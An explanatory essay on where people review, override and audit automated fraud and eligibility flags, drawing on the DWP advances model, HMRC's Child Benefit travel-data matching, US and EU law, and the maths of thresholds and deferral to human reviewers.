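# Human oversight of automated systems that judge people's behaviour: where to review, override and audit

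## How a system flags a person, and where people can step in

Banks, tax offices and welfare agencies use automated systems to flag people whose behaviour looks fraudulent or who seem to be drawing money they no longer qualify for. Some are machine-learning models that have learned patterns from past cases. Others only compare two lists, such as benefit claimants and airline passengers. Either kind can lead an organisation to take an adverse action, which is a step that hurts the person, such as blocking a payment, suspending a benefit, sending a debt notice or making an accusation.

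Human oversight is the usual safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Simple list-matching needs oversight as much as AI does. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, takes the same view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

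The deployer is the organisation that uses a system on people, whether or not it built the system. Many systems produce a risk score, a number that should rise with the chance of fraud or ineligibility. The threshold is the score at which the deployer starts to treat a case differently. A flag marks a person, claim or payment as suspicious, and list-matching produces flags without a score. A false positive is a flag on someone who has done nothing wrong. The reviewer is the person who examines a flagged case and can accept or reject the system's output.

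### From a definition of fraud to a retrained model

About a dozen steps make up the whole process. Software may carry out most of them, but somebody makes a choice at every one.

| Step | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|
| Define the target | Which behaviour counts as fraud or ineligibility, and which record will stand in for it |
| Collect and match data | Which records to join, and how far back to look |
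| Write rules or train a model | Which rules to apply, or which past cases to learn from |
| Score | Whom to score, when, and on which facts |
| Set thresholds | How many innocent people to trouble for each fraud caught |
| Flag | What a flag sets off: a place in a queue, a hold, an outright block |
| Review | Who looks at the case, with what information and how much time |
| Adverse action | Whether to act, and whether to hear from the person first |
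| Notice | What to tell the person, and what proof to ask for |
| Appeal | Who decides it, and what evidence is enough |
| Audit | Which decisions to re-examine, including cases the system never flagged |
| Retrain | Which recorded outcomes to trust, and when to rebuild or withdraw the system |

A British example illustrates each of them. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave 1.4 million of these advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. It runs a machine-learning model on the requests before paying. Suppose a 58-year-old man asks for an advance.

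Before the model could assess any request, DWP had to decide what it should look for. Fraud requires intent to deceive, which no database records directly. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the tool, the model learns from the outcomes of earlier requests, so its working definition of fraud is whatever earlier decisions recorded as fraud. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, dates the model's use to around 2022.

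When the man applies, the Universal Credit system passes his claim data to the model, which estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the score is low and no other fraud control flags him, DWP approves the request automatically and typically pays the same day. If the score is high, the request goes to an employee, who reviews all the relevant information available and decides whether to pay. The employee does not see the score. DWP also mixes the model's referrals with a control group, so the employee does not know that the model sent the case. DWP says it does this to guard against human bias. One such bias is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

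If the employee approves the payment, the money typically arrives a day later than it otherwise would. If the employee refuses, the man can ask again or appeal, as with any other payment decision, and his main claim continues separately. There is no separate appeal for people the model flagged. It is hard to see how one would work, because the employee who refused him does not know whether the model flagged him.

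His age matters here, though nobody looking at his case alone could know it. DWP later analysed a year of requests in a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which compares age groups. The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer applicants aged 55 to 65 as applicants aged 35 to 44. Referrals of the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to end in a refusal, so they were less often correct. DWP judged it reasonable to keep the model running, and decided to retrain it.

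HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, arranged the steps differently when it looked for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office compared airline data with the list of claimants and gave HMRC the details of those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, HMRC made some early checks and then opened an enquiry. It suspended the payments immediately, before hearing from the claimant, and wrote to ask for proof of residence.

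During the pilot, staff first searched payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before any contact. HMRC dropped that check for the full rollout in August 2025 because it could not use experienced compliance staff as planned and thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. By October it had opened 23,794 enquiries, and dropping the check had left eligible parents without their money.

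### Why behaviour is hard to score

Any system that judges behaviour works from a proxy, meaning recorded data that stands in for what the deployer wants to know. HMRC, for example, used records of people's intended flights to infer where they lived. A cancelled trip could look like a departure, and someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, over the land border, could look like someone who had never returned.

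Payroll records could clear some claimants, but for many, HMRC could confirm where they lived only if they phoned or wrote back. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated in the rollout were confirmed cases of ineligibility, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. If that is right, either some eligible people in the pilot failed to produce the paperwork, or some ineligible people in the rollout were wrongly cleared by phone. We can't tell which from the percentages, but in both cases the recorded rate of ineligibility depends partly on how much proof HMRC demanded.

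A model that learns from past cases has this problem because its labels, the record of which cases were fraud, come from earlier investigations. DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses the payment, so wrongly refusing an honest applicant also counts as a success for the model. If nobody investigated a case, the record doesn't contain its true outcome, a gap that researchers call selective labels. Slow enforcement widens this gap. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a study of payment fraud on an online platform, many accounts that the method flagged were not yet on the list of known fraudsters because enforcement was slow. The platform later banned them, so their absence from the list was not evidence of innocence.

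*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company data, shows how badly this can mislead. In one task, the agent had to find which of 308 couriers had stolen orders. The company's risk engine had warned all of them but deactivated none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained a model on past enforcement, labelling a courier a thief if the engine had deactivated that courier or staff had confirmed a theft. The model reached an AUC of .932 on later data, meaning it ranked a random labelled thief above a random labelled non-thief about 93 times in 100. After adding cost thresholds and eligibility rules, the agent acted against only one courier, who was not a thief, and missed all 78 thieves. This is weak evidence about the agent's judgement, because the task's instructions recommended those labels, but it is better evidence that a model can agree closely with past enforcement and still miss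 everyone it should find.

One partial remedy is for people to review some cases chosen at random. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes how card-fraud teams routinely do this with transactions, whatever their score, because existing models may miss new kinds of fraud. The findings go back into the system as new rules or training data.

Fraudsters also adapt to the systems that flag them. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to pass and which to send to human investigators. People who want to cheat it probe for weaknesses, and fraudulent orders then gather just below the threshold for investigation. The system responds by giving more weight to cases near that threshold when it learns from new outcomes. DWP presumably withholds its model's design and training data from the public partly because fraudsters adapt, but this secrecy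 also leaves honest applicants with little they can dispute.

### Rare fraud and the choice of threshold

Because most people are not committing fraud, even a system that seems accurate can flag more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments (0.1%) are fraudulent, and a system catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 800 fraudulent payments and 4,995 legitimate ones.

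- True flags: 80% of 1,000 = 800
- False flags: 0.5% of 999,000 = 4,995
- Share of flags that are right: 800 / (800 + 4,995) = 13.8%
- Review at five minutes each: 5,795 × 5 minutes = about 483 hours

Reviewing the flags would take one person roughly thirteen weeks of full-time work, and the system would still miss 200 frauds. A reviewer who cleared every flag without reading it would be right 86% of the time but would stop no fraud, and upholding every flag would harm the people behind 4,995 honest payments.

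Even if the system caught every fraud, the share of correct flags would rise only to about 17%. Halving the rate of wrong flags to 0.25% instead would raise it to 24%. Most flags are wrong mainly because fraud is rare. If 1% of payments were fraudulent, 62% of the same system's flags would be right.

Real figures can be similar. In *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026), investigators spent five months checking alerts about misuse of a security platform. Of 173 alerts from a new model, 23 (13%) were right, compared with 71 of 1,925 (under 4%) from the existing rules. Confirmed cases are also scarce at DWP, which told a parliamentary committee that over three years its staff had rejected around 7,000 advance requests that the model had identified as high-risk. There were 1.4 million advances in a single year, which makes the yearly rate very roughly one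 such refusal for every 600 advances.

The imagined system's flags are 138 times as likely to be right as a random pick from the same payments, which is a generous figure. When DWP compared its model's referrals with a random sample that staff also reviewed, the ratio was 2.9.

A deployer can cut false positives by raising the threshold, at the price of missing more fraud. Where to stop depends on what each mistake costs, and Butler and colleagues derive the answer for a shop. An order of value *v* should pass without investigation if its probability of fraud is below

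1 − (*vd* − *c*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*)

where *m* is the profit margin, *d* the share of the order's value that the shop loses if it lets a fraud through, *c* the cost of an investigation, and *f* the cost of bothering an honest customer. For $500 shoes at a 10% margin (so that *d* is 0.9), suppose an investigation costs $10. If the shop prices an honest customer's annoyance at $20, it should investigate any order with more than about a 15% chance of fraud. If it prices the annoyance at $200, the line moves to 37%.

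Those two answers differ only because someone chose a different number; the customers are the same. A shop has a commercial reason to choose carefully, because annoyed customers leave. Benefit claimants cannot go elsewhere, so an agency that counted only its own costs could set *f* close to zero and flag more people.

Fraud teams often use two thresholds. In the arrangement Deng (2026) describes in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, the system approves low-scoring events, an analyst reviews those in the middle, and the system blocks high-scoring ones. The system can err by approving a fraud or by blocking an honest customer, so the organisation sets a separate limit on how often it will tolerate each error.

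### Who does the overseeing

A review examines one flagged case. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the system's output. An audit comes later and examines many decisions, or the system itself, to find errors and their causes. The DWP employee reviews the 58-year-old's request and overrides the flag by paying him, without ever knowing he was flagged. It took an audit to find that the model over-refers people of his age.

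The people involved also have different roles. One approves each decision before it takes effect. Another monitors a system that runs without waiting for approval, and steps in when something looks wrong. Someone else decides what the system may be used for, where the thresholds lie and when to switch it off. These roles are usually called human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command, labels that *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) traces to EU guidelines of 2019.

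HMRC was monitoring the rollout by the end of October 2025, when it stopped opening new enquiries after calls from claimants had risen during the month. Limits on the scheme were weaker. HMRC had appointed no single senior owner, and although a cross-government board had approved the expansion, HMRC did not have to tell it about later changes. HMRC therefore dropped the payroll check as an operational decision, without much challenge from above.

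*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with automation in software security, argues that most disputes about human oversight come down to whether a person approves each action or sets limits in advance and supervises. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between a person whose approval the process requires, who is part of that process, and an overseer, who watches from outside and can correct it. The same person may do both jobs, but the jobs remain separate. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes from this distinction that an approver who routinely passes everything provides no oversight.

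That is a fair criticism of rubber-stamping, but it seems too strict as a definition. DWP cannot refuse an advance without its employee, who is also the person best placed to notice that a particular flag is wrong before it causes harm. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the whole vocabulary, arguing that describing a human as in, on or next to a loop explains little about who controls what. It is safer to ask what a given person can see and stop.

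The degree of automation can differ from one part of a process to the next, an idea that goes back to Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying that action out. A designer can set each stage anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. They also warned that automation changes the work left to people and can give the operator the new task of coordinating with the machine. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) credits their scheme with shaping decades of research on automation.

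All four stages are automatic for a low-scoring advance request, but for a high-scoring one a person makes the decision after software acquires and analyses the information. DWP's assurance that a human always decides is therefore true only of the requests its model refers, since the rest can go through without a human decision. In the Child Benefit rollout, dropping the payroll check removed human judgement from the analysis stage but did not change the action, which was immediate suspension.

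There are four views on where people should step in. The first is that a person should decide every case before anyone faces adverse action. The second is that the system should decide the clear cases and leave the rest to human reviewers. The third is that the deployer should act immediately, before the money is gone, and correct its mistakes afterwards. The fourth is that reviewing cases comes too late, and people should instead oversee how an organisation designs and uses the system.

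## First view: a person should decide before anyone is harmed

On this view, a bank or benefits agency should not act against a person solely because an automated system has flagged them. Someone with the power to reject the flag should examine the case first, and the person flagged should have a chance to explain.

A flag is only a suspicion, and often a weak one. In the worked example of rare fraud, about six in seven flagged payments were legitimate. HMRC's travel-data matches were more reliable. But if the 38% confirmation rate from the rollout holds for all its enquiries, HMRC suspended payments in roughly 14,750 cases without showing that the parent was ineligible.

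The flagged person also tends to have information that the system lacks. A parent knows that she flew back to Dublin and took the bus home to Belfast, but even improved HMRC matching software could not detect the bus ride from airline data. *Meaningful Human Intervention (2025)*, a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, or AP), gives similar examples. A misplaced comma can make an amount look suspiciously large, though a person would see at once that it was a typo. An address field may be empty because the person lives at a protected address.

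Someone should also be answerable for the decision. A reviewer can give reasons, listen to a reply and reconsider, and a manager or a court can question the reviewer afterwards. If staff can only repeat the computer's output, the claimant can't argue the case with anyone able to reconsider it.

The review should happen before the adverse action because paying people back does not always put things right. Someone who lives from one benefit payment to the next may miss the rent while waiting, and a back payment two months later won't undo an eviction. The agency can usually afford to pay one more instalment while it checks, and it may be able to recover the money. The argument is weaker for card fraud, where a thief can empty an account in minutes.

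This view depends on reviewers being able to find information the model didn't have, rather than on their being better than models at spotting fraud. AP accepts that reviewers have their own biases and may struggle to weigh many factors at once. A reviewer who sees only the model's data and cannot contact anyone has much less to add.

On this view, a person should decide, and the flagged person should get a hearing. The laws that come closest to it differ in which of the two they require.

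### The American rule on data matching

Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988, when agencies were already comparing computer files to find people who were drawing benefits improperly. Its rules now form part of Title 5, § 552a, of the U.S. Code. They apply when an agency compares computerised sets of records to check whether people qualify for a federal benefit, or to recover money from them. Before it can suspend, reduce, end or finally refuse a payment because of a match, the agency must normally do three things in order:

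1. **Verify the information independently.** If the match concerns income or an asset, the agency has to confirm the amount, the period, and whether the person really had access to it for their own use.
2. **Send a notice.** The notice must state the findings and tell the person how to contest them.
3. **Wait.** The person gets whatever time the programme's own rules allow for a reply, or 30 days if they set no period.

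The requirement to check access matters because a match can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a comparison with bank records finds $9,000 in an account under a claimant's name. The money may belong to her mother, and the claimant may be a second signatory only so that she can pay the care home.

HMRC's rollout would have failed this test if an American agency had run it on a federal benefit, because it suspended payments first. Even the pilot's payroll check would probably not have counted as independent verification, because a missing payroll record did not confirm that a parent had left.

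The Act does not mention a human reviewer in this procedure. The agency has to investigate and confirm, which in 1988 meant that a member of staff did it, but the protection comes from the evidence, the notice and the waiting time. An agency that automated the verification could arguably still comply, so the Act regulates the hearing much more strictly than it regulates who decides.

The procedure has two exceptions. Each agency that takes part in matching must have a Data Integrity Board, a committee of senior officials. The board can waive independent verification if the data are limited to who received a federal benefit and how much, and if the board has a high degree of confidence that the data are accurate. The person still gets the notice and the time to respond. An agency can also act early if waiting might threaten public health or safety, but not because it risks losing money.

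Other matches fall outside the procedure altogether:

- matches for tax administration, and some that intercept tax refunds;
- matches by the Department of Health and Human Services or its inspector general to look for fraud, waste and abuse, which Congress excluded in 2010;
- matches that use only the agency's own records, unless the aim is to act against federal staff;
- matches by a law-enforcement agency to gather evidence against a named person, once it has opened an investigation;
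- matches for statistics, research, counterintelligence or security clearances.

The exclusion for an agency's own records probably matters most today. The Act would not cover a model that scored claimants using only the files of the agency that pays them, though its mistaken flags could do as much damage as a bad match with outside data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that agencies interpreted the Act's scope differently, and attributed this partly to unclear guidance from the White House budget office.

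Besides individual checks, the Act requires the board to approve each matching agreement, normally after seeing a cost-benefit analysis, and to review every programme once a year. An agreement lasts at most 18 months and can be extended for one more year if nothing changes. An agency that supplies records must stop if it has reason to believe that the recipient is skipping verification or notice, so someone outside the recipient agency has both the duty and the means to object.

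### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law puts more weight on the person who decides. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit clearly qualifies. Sending a case to a queue might not, if nothing happens to the person while the case waits. Unlike the American Act, the article applies to private companies as well as public bodies, and it applies even when an organisation uses only its own records.

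A fully automated decision is nevertheless lawful in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

When an automated decision rests on a contract or the person's consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the decision. These rights can apply after the decision, so someone may lose an account first and speak to a human later. If a law authorises the automation, the legislature chooses the safeguards. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example of what such a law might cover. Article 23 also lets governments restrict these rights by law for purposes including crime prevention, taxation and social security, provided the restriction is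 necessary and proportionate. Governments therefore have a lawful way to automate fraud checks. The UK inherited Article 22 but has since loosened its version.

The word "solely" creates the greatest difficulty. If any human involvement were enough, a deployer could avoid the rule by hiring one person to approve every decision without reviewing it. The involvement therefore has to be meaningful. AP quotes guidelines from the European data protection authorities under which an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement".

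### Two rulings on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related way of avoiding the article in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

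The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. On those facts, the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA would say that it had decided nothing, and the bank did not know how the score worked.

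The ruling probably reaches beyond credit. If a company sells fraud scores to banks, and the banks close nearly every account with a high score, the company itself may be taking automated decisions. Having a human sign off last doesn't settle the matter, because a court can ask how much that person relied on the score. DWP's advances model would do fairly well on this test because employees never see the score and so can't rely on it, although the model still determines whose requests they examine.

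Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far a change in their data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

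An explanation of this kind makes a hearing useful. A parent who learns only that HMRC doubts her eligibility has to guess what to send. If she learns that HMRC found a flight out but no flight back, and would not have written if it had found one, she knows to look for the bus ticket. The same explanation could help a fraudster, who would learn that a return booking prevents payments from being stopped. The court's procedure for trade secrets could be a model for resolving that conflict, because someone other than the deployer decides how much to disclose.

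Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. An organisation could then call automation necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. That would weaken the first view, because a human could almost always have made the decision. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The existing article applies until the Council and the European Parliament adopt a final text.

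### What makes a review meaningful

AP's draft attempts to set out the conditions a deployer would have to arrange, grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance. It covers practical matters such as workload, training and the order in which reviewers see information. AP presents it as an aid to judgement and warns against treating it as a checklist.

Under AP's most useful test, reviewers should consider everything relevant to the decision, which may include facts the algorithm never processed. If they are not free to judge whether such facts matter, AP thinks the decision could still count as solely automated, even though a person formally made it. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who could see only the clock-in time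 would have had to agree with the algorithm.

Reviewers need the authority to act on what they learn, but an organisation can take that authority away while still formally allowing them to override the system. AP describes a hypothetical firm that handles claims for insurers and tells both the designers of its algorithm and its reviewers not to find in the policyholder's favour too often.

In another example, an interviewer doubts that a job applicant can lead a team, but an algorithm has scored the applicant 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The interviewer may defer to the score because a number seems more reliable than an impression from a conversation. Fraud reviewers could easily face the same problem when a claimant sounds honest but has a high risk score. DWP's practice of hiding the score is one way to address this, but it also prevents the employee from asking why the score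 was high.

Reviewers may need to contact someone about an odd or missing entry, but AP notes that a request for more information can itself be a burden and that privacy law limits what reviewers may collect. AP thinks deployers can generally organise meaningful review quite well for systems that use simple rules. Machine learning makes this harder because it can be difficult to see how the system got from the data to the result.

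California has written a shorter definition into binding rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology apply when a business uses such technology, without human involvement, for significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs or health care. Businesses that already do this must comply by 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer:

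- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- analyses the output together with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

If the reviewer falls short on any of these, the business must tell people about the technology before using it on them and generally let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. California therefore accepts review after a decision instead of before it, which is a large concession from the viewpoint of someone who has already lost their account.

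The rules also let a business leave out of its notices any information that would compromise its ability to resist fraud. The state privacy law behind the rules doesn't apply to public agencies, and it exempts personal data that financial institutions handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Much of the fraud detection that banks and welfare offices do therefore falls outside the rules.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

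The EU's AI Act places duties on the organisation that builds an AI system, which it calls the provider, and on the deployer. The strictest apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
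- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell people that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

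These articles require that a reviewer be able to override an output, which is compatible with a system that acts unless someone intervenes. They don't require a human to approve every high-risk decision, though they are often read that way. Article 14 requires confirmation before action only for the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. Legislators could have used the same wording for benefit fraud, but they didn't.

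The duties also cover less fraud detection than one might expect. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it would apply these points.

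| What the system does | Draft classification | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud, after which a case handler decides | High-risk | A flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal |
| Chooses which office should handle a benefit claim | Outside point 5(a) | It doesn't assess eligibility |
| Looks for forged documents in loan applications | Outside point 5(b) | Its main purpose is to detect fraud, even if the lender also uses the output to judge creditworthiness |
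| Looks for money laundering | Outside point 5(b), unless it also helps to assess creditworthiness | The fraud exemption doesn't cover it, but it doesn't normally assess credit either |
| Assesses risk or sets prices for life or health insurance, and can also detect fraud | High-risk | Point 5(c), on insurance, has no fraud exemption |
| Checks whether health-insurance claims are valid | Outside point 5(c) | It deals with claims, and not with risk assessment or pricing |

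In the sickness-benefit example, the Commission's view is that having a person make every final decision doesn't make the system harmless, because adding a human doesn't change what the system is for. It treats the flag itself as consequential because the flag determines who faces delay and further questions. Providers can sometimes exempt a system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, as a personal fraud score generally does.

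A bank and a welfare office could therefore flag the same woman using similar models, and only the welfare office would owe her competent oversight under the Act. The bank would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR if it froze her account automatically. This difference is hard to justify by the harm, since a frozen current account can stop someone paying rent just as a suspended benefit can. A simple comparison of two lists probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because the definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. HMRC's matching would most likely have fallen outside the Act for that reason had it happened in the EU.

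The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. In the draft general principles (2026), it acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that consultation would run until 23 July, with a final version due by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

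The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. According to the preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 stayed the same.

Systems already in use have longer to comply with the oversight duties. A lender that starts using a credit-scoring system before December 2027 will have to comply only if the design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change. A welfare agency could therefore use an existing fraud model for almost four more years before the duties apply to it.

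### Can a legal duty make the review real?

The main objection to the first view is that a law can require a human reviewer without ensuring that cases are properly reviewed. If one person had a 37.5-hour week to clear the 5,795 flags from the worked example, they would have about 23 seconds for each. The organisation could still truthfully report that a human examined every flag, and it could blame that person when something went wrong. Experiments on whether reviewers notice errors even when they have enough time have not produced very reassuring results.

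Supporters reply that the law already requires more than a human presence. Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support, and a reviewer with 23 seconds hardly has the necessary support. The data protection authorities do not count token involvement, and California requires actual analysis. On this reading, rubber-stamping breaks the law, and the remedy is to enforce it.

The reply is right about what the rules say, but they are hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address effective human oversight. An inspector can read a training record or a job description, but will find it much harder to establish whether a reviewer remained aware of automation bias after two hundred similar cases.

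The SCHUFA ruling suggests looking at results instead, specifically how often the human follows the machine. That helps only if someone also knows how often the machine is right. Suppose a reviewer upholds 95% of the 5,795 flags, or about 5,505. Only 800 flags were correct, so at least 4,705 of those upheld are wrong and the review has failed. But if 95% of the flags had been correct, a careful reviewer would have upheld the same share. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether the review works, and a deployer often doesn't know the true error rate because of selective labels.

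The American Act is less exposed to this problem, although it is much older and never mentions automation bias. Verification produces a record, such as a letter from an employer or a bank's confirmation of who can use an account. An inspector can check whether that record is on file and whether it predates the suspension. The notice and the 30 days also give the claimant, who has the strongest reason to find a mistake, a chance to do so. If I were a claimant, I would rather have that chance than an assurance that a trained official had looked at my case.

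A weakness of notice is that some people never answer. They may be ill, they may have moved, or they may not understand the letter. An agency that stops a benefit after 30 days without a reply has followed the procedure, but it may know no more about the claimant than it did on the day of the match. These claimants still depend on a member of staff having time to phone them.

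## Second view: people should review only the cases the machine cannot settle

Reviewers have limited time, so on the second view a deployer should let the machine settle the clear cases and have people review those that are doubtful or where a mistake would be serious. Many fraud teams already work this way, and machine-learning researchers have studied at length how to choose which cases go to people.

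The reviewer who had one week for 5,795 flags could spend about 23 seconds on each. If the machine could reliably settle nine in ten, the reviewer would have nearly four minutes for each of the others, which is enough to read an account history. Honest people can benefit too, because DWP typically pays an advance the same day if the system approves it and a day later if an employee has to.

### Where the two thresholds should lie

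With two thresholds, the system approves cases with low scores, blocks those with high scores and leaves the rest to a person. The best thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose a missed fraud costs 200, a wrongful block costs 40 and a review costs 4. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is fraudulent. This has to be a calibrated estimate, meaning that about 30% of the payments given a *p* of 0.3 really are fraudulent. The average cost of each choice is then:

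- Approve: 200*p*
- Block: 40(1 − *p*)
- Review by someone who never makes a mistake: 4

Review has a lower expected loss than approval when 200*p* > 4, which means *p* is above 0.02. It has a lower expected loss than blocking when 40(1 − *p*) > 4, which means *p* is below 0.90. If reviewers made no mistakes, they should see every case with *p* between 0.02 and 0.90.

Now suppose that reviewers miss 20% of frauds and wrongly block 5% of honest payments. Their mistakes add to the cost of a review:

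4 + 0.20 × 200*p* + 0.05 × 40(1 − *p*) = 6 + 38*p*

- Review beats approval when 200*p* > 6 + 38*p*, so when *p* > 6/162, or about 0.037.
- Review beats blocking when 40 − 40*p* > 6 + 38*p*, so when *p* < 34/78, or about 0.436.

| Chance of fraud | Approve | Block | Perfect review | Fallible review | Cheapest with fallible reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 39.6 | 4 | 6.4 | Approve |
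| 0.10 | 20 | 36 | 4 | 9.8 | Review |
| 0.20 | 40 | 32 | 4 | 13.6 | Review |
| 0.50 | 100 | 20 | 4 | 25 | Block |
| 0.95 | 190 | 2 | 4 | 42.1 | Block |

In the row for 0.50, 50 of every 100 payments are honest. Reviewers would correctly approve 47 or 48 of these, which is worth 1,900, but they would also let through 10 frauds, costing 2,000, and their time would cost another 400. At these prices, the deployer should block all 100 payments without review, even though half of the customers have done nothing wrong.

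More accurate reviewers would help those customers far more than cheaper reviews would. If reviewers missed 5% of frauds rather than 20%, the upper threshold would rise from 0.436 to 0.71. Making reviews free instead would raise it only to 0.487. A deployer that wants people to decide more of the serious cases should therefore improve reviewers' ability to recognise fraud.

Review also does not benefit all honest customers equally. Without reviewers, the cheapest policy would be to block every payment with *p* above one in six and approve the rest. Review therefore gives honest customers whose payments fall between one in six and 0.436 a chance to avoid a block. For those whose payments fall between 0.037 and one in six, it only adds a delay and a small risk of wrongful refusal.

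*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) derives the same kind of rule and adds that sending a group of cases to people raises accuracy only if the people are right more often than the model on those cases. Yu, Liu and Zhang tested this with simulated reviewers and a model that predicts when a river is warm enough to harm salmon. The model was right 93% of the time on the days it sent for review. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. A less accurate reviewer can still be worth having if the mistakes they prevent are serious. But a deployer that has never measured its reviewers' errors can't tell where its thresholds should be.

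### How quickly the benefit runs out

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, studied how much human review is worthwhile. They tried 900 pairs of thresholds on 10,000 simulated cases and judged the results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the system finds most of the true cases and most of the cases it picks out are true. With people reviewing 20% of cases, the best pair of thresholds reached an F1 of about 0.93. Beyond a moderate amount of review, each extra case reviewed raised F1 only slightly.

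If both kinds of mistake count equally, a review by a perfect reviewer prevents min(*p*, 1 − *p*) mistakes on average. That is half a mistake when *p* is 0.5, but only a twentieth when *p* is 0.05. After the most doubtful cases, reviewers mostly confirm decisions the machine would have got right. With the costs of 200 and 40, the most valuable case to review is one where *p* is one in six instead of one half, so a fraud team shouldn't simply send its reviewers the cases that score closest to 50%.

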